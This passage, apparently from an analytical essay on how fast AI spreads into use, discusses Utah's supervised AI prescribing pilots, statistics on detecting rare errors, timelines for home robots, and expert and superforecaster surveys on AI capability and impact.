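A shortage of capacity would probably affect households first. Some companies pay many times more for a heavy user of coding agents than a consumer pays for a subscription. If providers sell scarce capacity to whoever pays most, firms will be able to run long, expensive agent tasks years before households can. That would restore the older pattern of technology reaching industry before homes, for much the same reason that only hotels could justify a $350 dishwasher.

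#### Regulated decisions

In medicine, AI's capability has been a poor guide to when it is deployed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan notes in his World Bank talk that official projections still show the profession growing for decades, and that the reason doesn't seem to be any known skill at which radiologists beat AI.

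Doctors have taken up AI faster for paperwork than for decisions. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI in some way, but in 2024 only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

Utah provides a more direct test. By January 2026 the state was letting the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes these as routine renewals based on medical guidelines. The scheme covers 191 common drugs, with renewals of up to 90 days, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A patient pays $4. A doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then reviewers sample about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See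 You Now*.

The system can also hand difficult cases to a person. When a reporter for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) tried to renew a normally eligible drug, the service refused and offered a video call with a doctor. Warehouse robots similarly leave awkward items for people to handle.

On October 5, 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne. The pilot has three stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

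The stages of supervision depend on the number of patients rather than elapsed time. At ten patients a day, Nolla would reach the last stage in 50 days, so the supervision itself doesn't impose a lag of decades.

However, 500 patients can reveal only fairly common mistakes. If one prescription in a thousand caused serious harm, the first 500 would have a 61% chance of including no such case (0.999⁵⁰⁰). To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, reviewers would need about 30,000 prescriptions without a serious error. That would take more than eight years at ten a day, or a month at a thousand a day. Regulators who want evidence before they allow more patients, and companies that need more patients to produce it, can therefore delay each other. Acne creams are a sensible place to start because a mistake rarely does much damage.

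Both schemes are pilots, so neither counts as routine industrial use yet. The best precedent for their spread may be the driverless taxi, which also needed permission place by place. Waymo went from one public service in 2020 to between 13 and 15 areas in 2026. At the same pace from October 2026, AI prescribing would reach about a dozen states by 2032. It could spread faster, because states can copy an agreement more easily than Waymo can prepare for a new city. But one death could also stop it for years, much as one accident stopped Cruise. Prescribing for serious illness without a doctor's approval will probably take longer.

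#### Physical work

Past lags are most useful for forecasting home robots, because a home robot is a machine with a price, repairs and a body that has to be safe near children. The five appliances and the computer took a median of at most 26 years to go from the first home product to a fifth of households. If 1X delivers its first home humanoids at the end of 2026, a 26-year lag would mean a fifth of households have one in about 2052. The computer's 18 years would give 2044, and the dishwasher's 55 would give 2081.

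Doubling every year from 10,000 households would bring the date forward to about 2038, and a date before 2035 would require much faster growth. Home products have spread somewhat faster in recent decades, which is a reason to expect the 2040s rather than the 2050s. Better software could help a lot, but the factories would still have to be built.

### What expert forecasters expect

The largest regular survey of AI forecasts covers capability and broad impact better than it covers use. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. Narayanan is a co-author. The survey also includes superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and members of the public.

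Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected between April 20 and May 11, 2026. None of its headline questions is about how many people or firms will use agents.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When will an AI model succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least 8 hours? | 2030 | 2028 |
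| What will be the longest task length at 80% success by the end of 2026? | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| If most panellists agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, when will that happen? | 2050 | 2047 |
| How likely is AI's impact by 2040 to match or exceed that of electricity? | 70% | about 66% |

The answers are medians, except in the last row, which adds up the average probabilities for three levels on a scale of technological importance.

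The short-term forecasts already look too cautious. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported that an Anthropic model could complete tasks 3 hours and 6 minutes long with 80% success. If that task length doubled every seven months, it would pass 8 hours in early 2027. If it grew tenfold a year, as in METR's more recent estimates, it would have passed 8 hours in October 2026. Progress would have to slow sharply for the experts' median forecast of 2030 to be right.

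In the question about general intelligence, a system qualifies if it is commercially available and outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as a human worker. A system could meet this definition while most employers still found people cheaper, so the date when one does is a poor substitute for a forecast of use.

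Experts put the chance of this agreement happening before 2100 at 80%. Combining the two medians therefore gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, rather than an even one, and 20% by 2039. The question also asks people to predict what the panel will later agree on, which isn't quite the same as predicting the event. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after a similar question led it to present the results incorrectly.

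The forecast about impact bears most directly on the argument over lags. Experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank with electricity, 24% that it will rank with agriculture and 11% that it will rank with the rise of humans. Electricity took about forty years to raise factory productivity, while 2040 is less than eighteen years after ChatGPT's release. The experts therefore put most of the probability on AI having at least as large an effect as electricity in less than half the time. Their average forecast has also risen, from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century.

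Surveys that do ask about agents are often too vague to check against outcomes. The engineering association IEEE surveyed technologists about 2026, and 41% chose errands and chores, such as ordering groceries, as a use for agents. eeNews Europe's headline *Agentic AI adoption seen reaching consumer scale in 2026* includes a date, but "consumer scale" could mean a million households or fifty million. With the year almost over, there is still no agreed count of households using agents.
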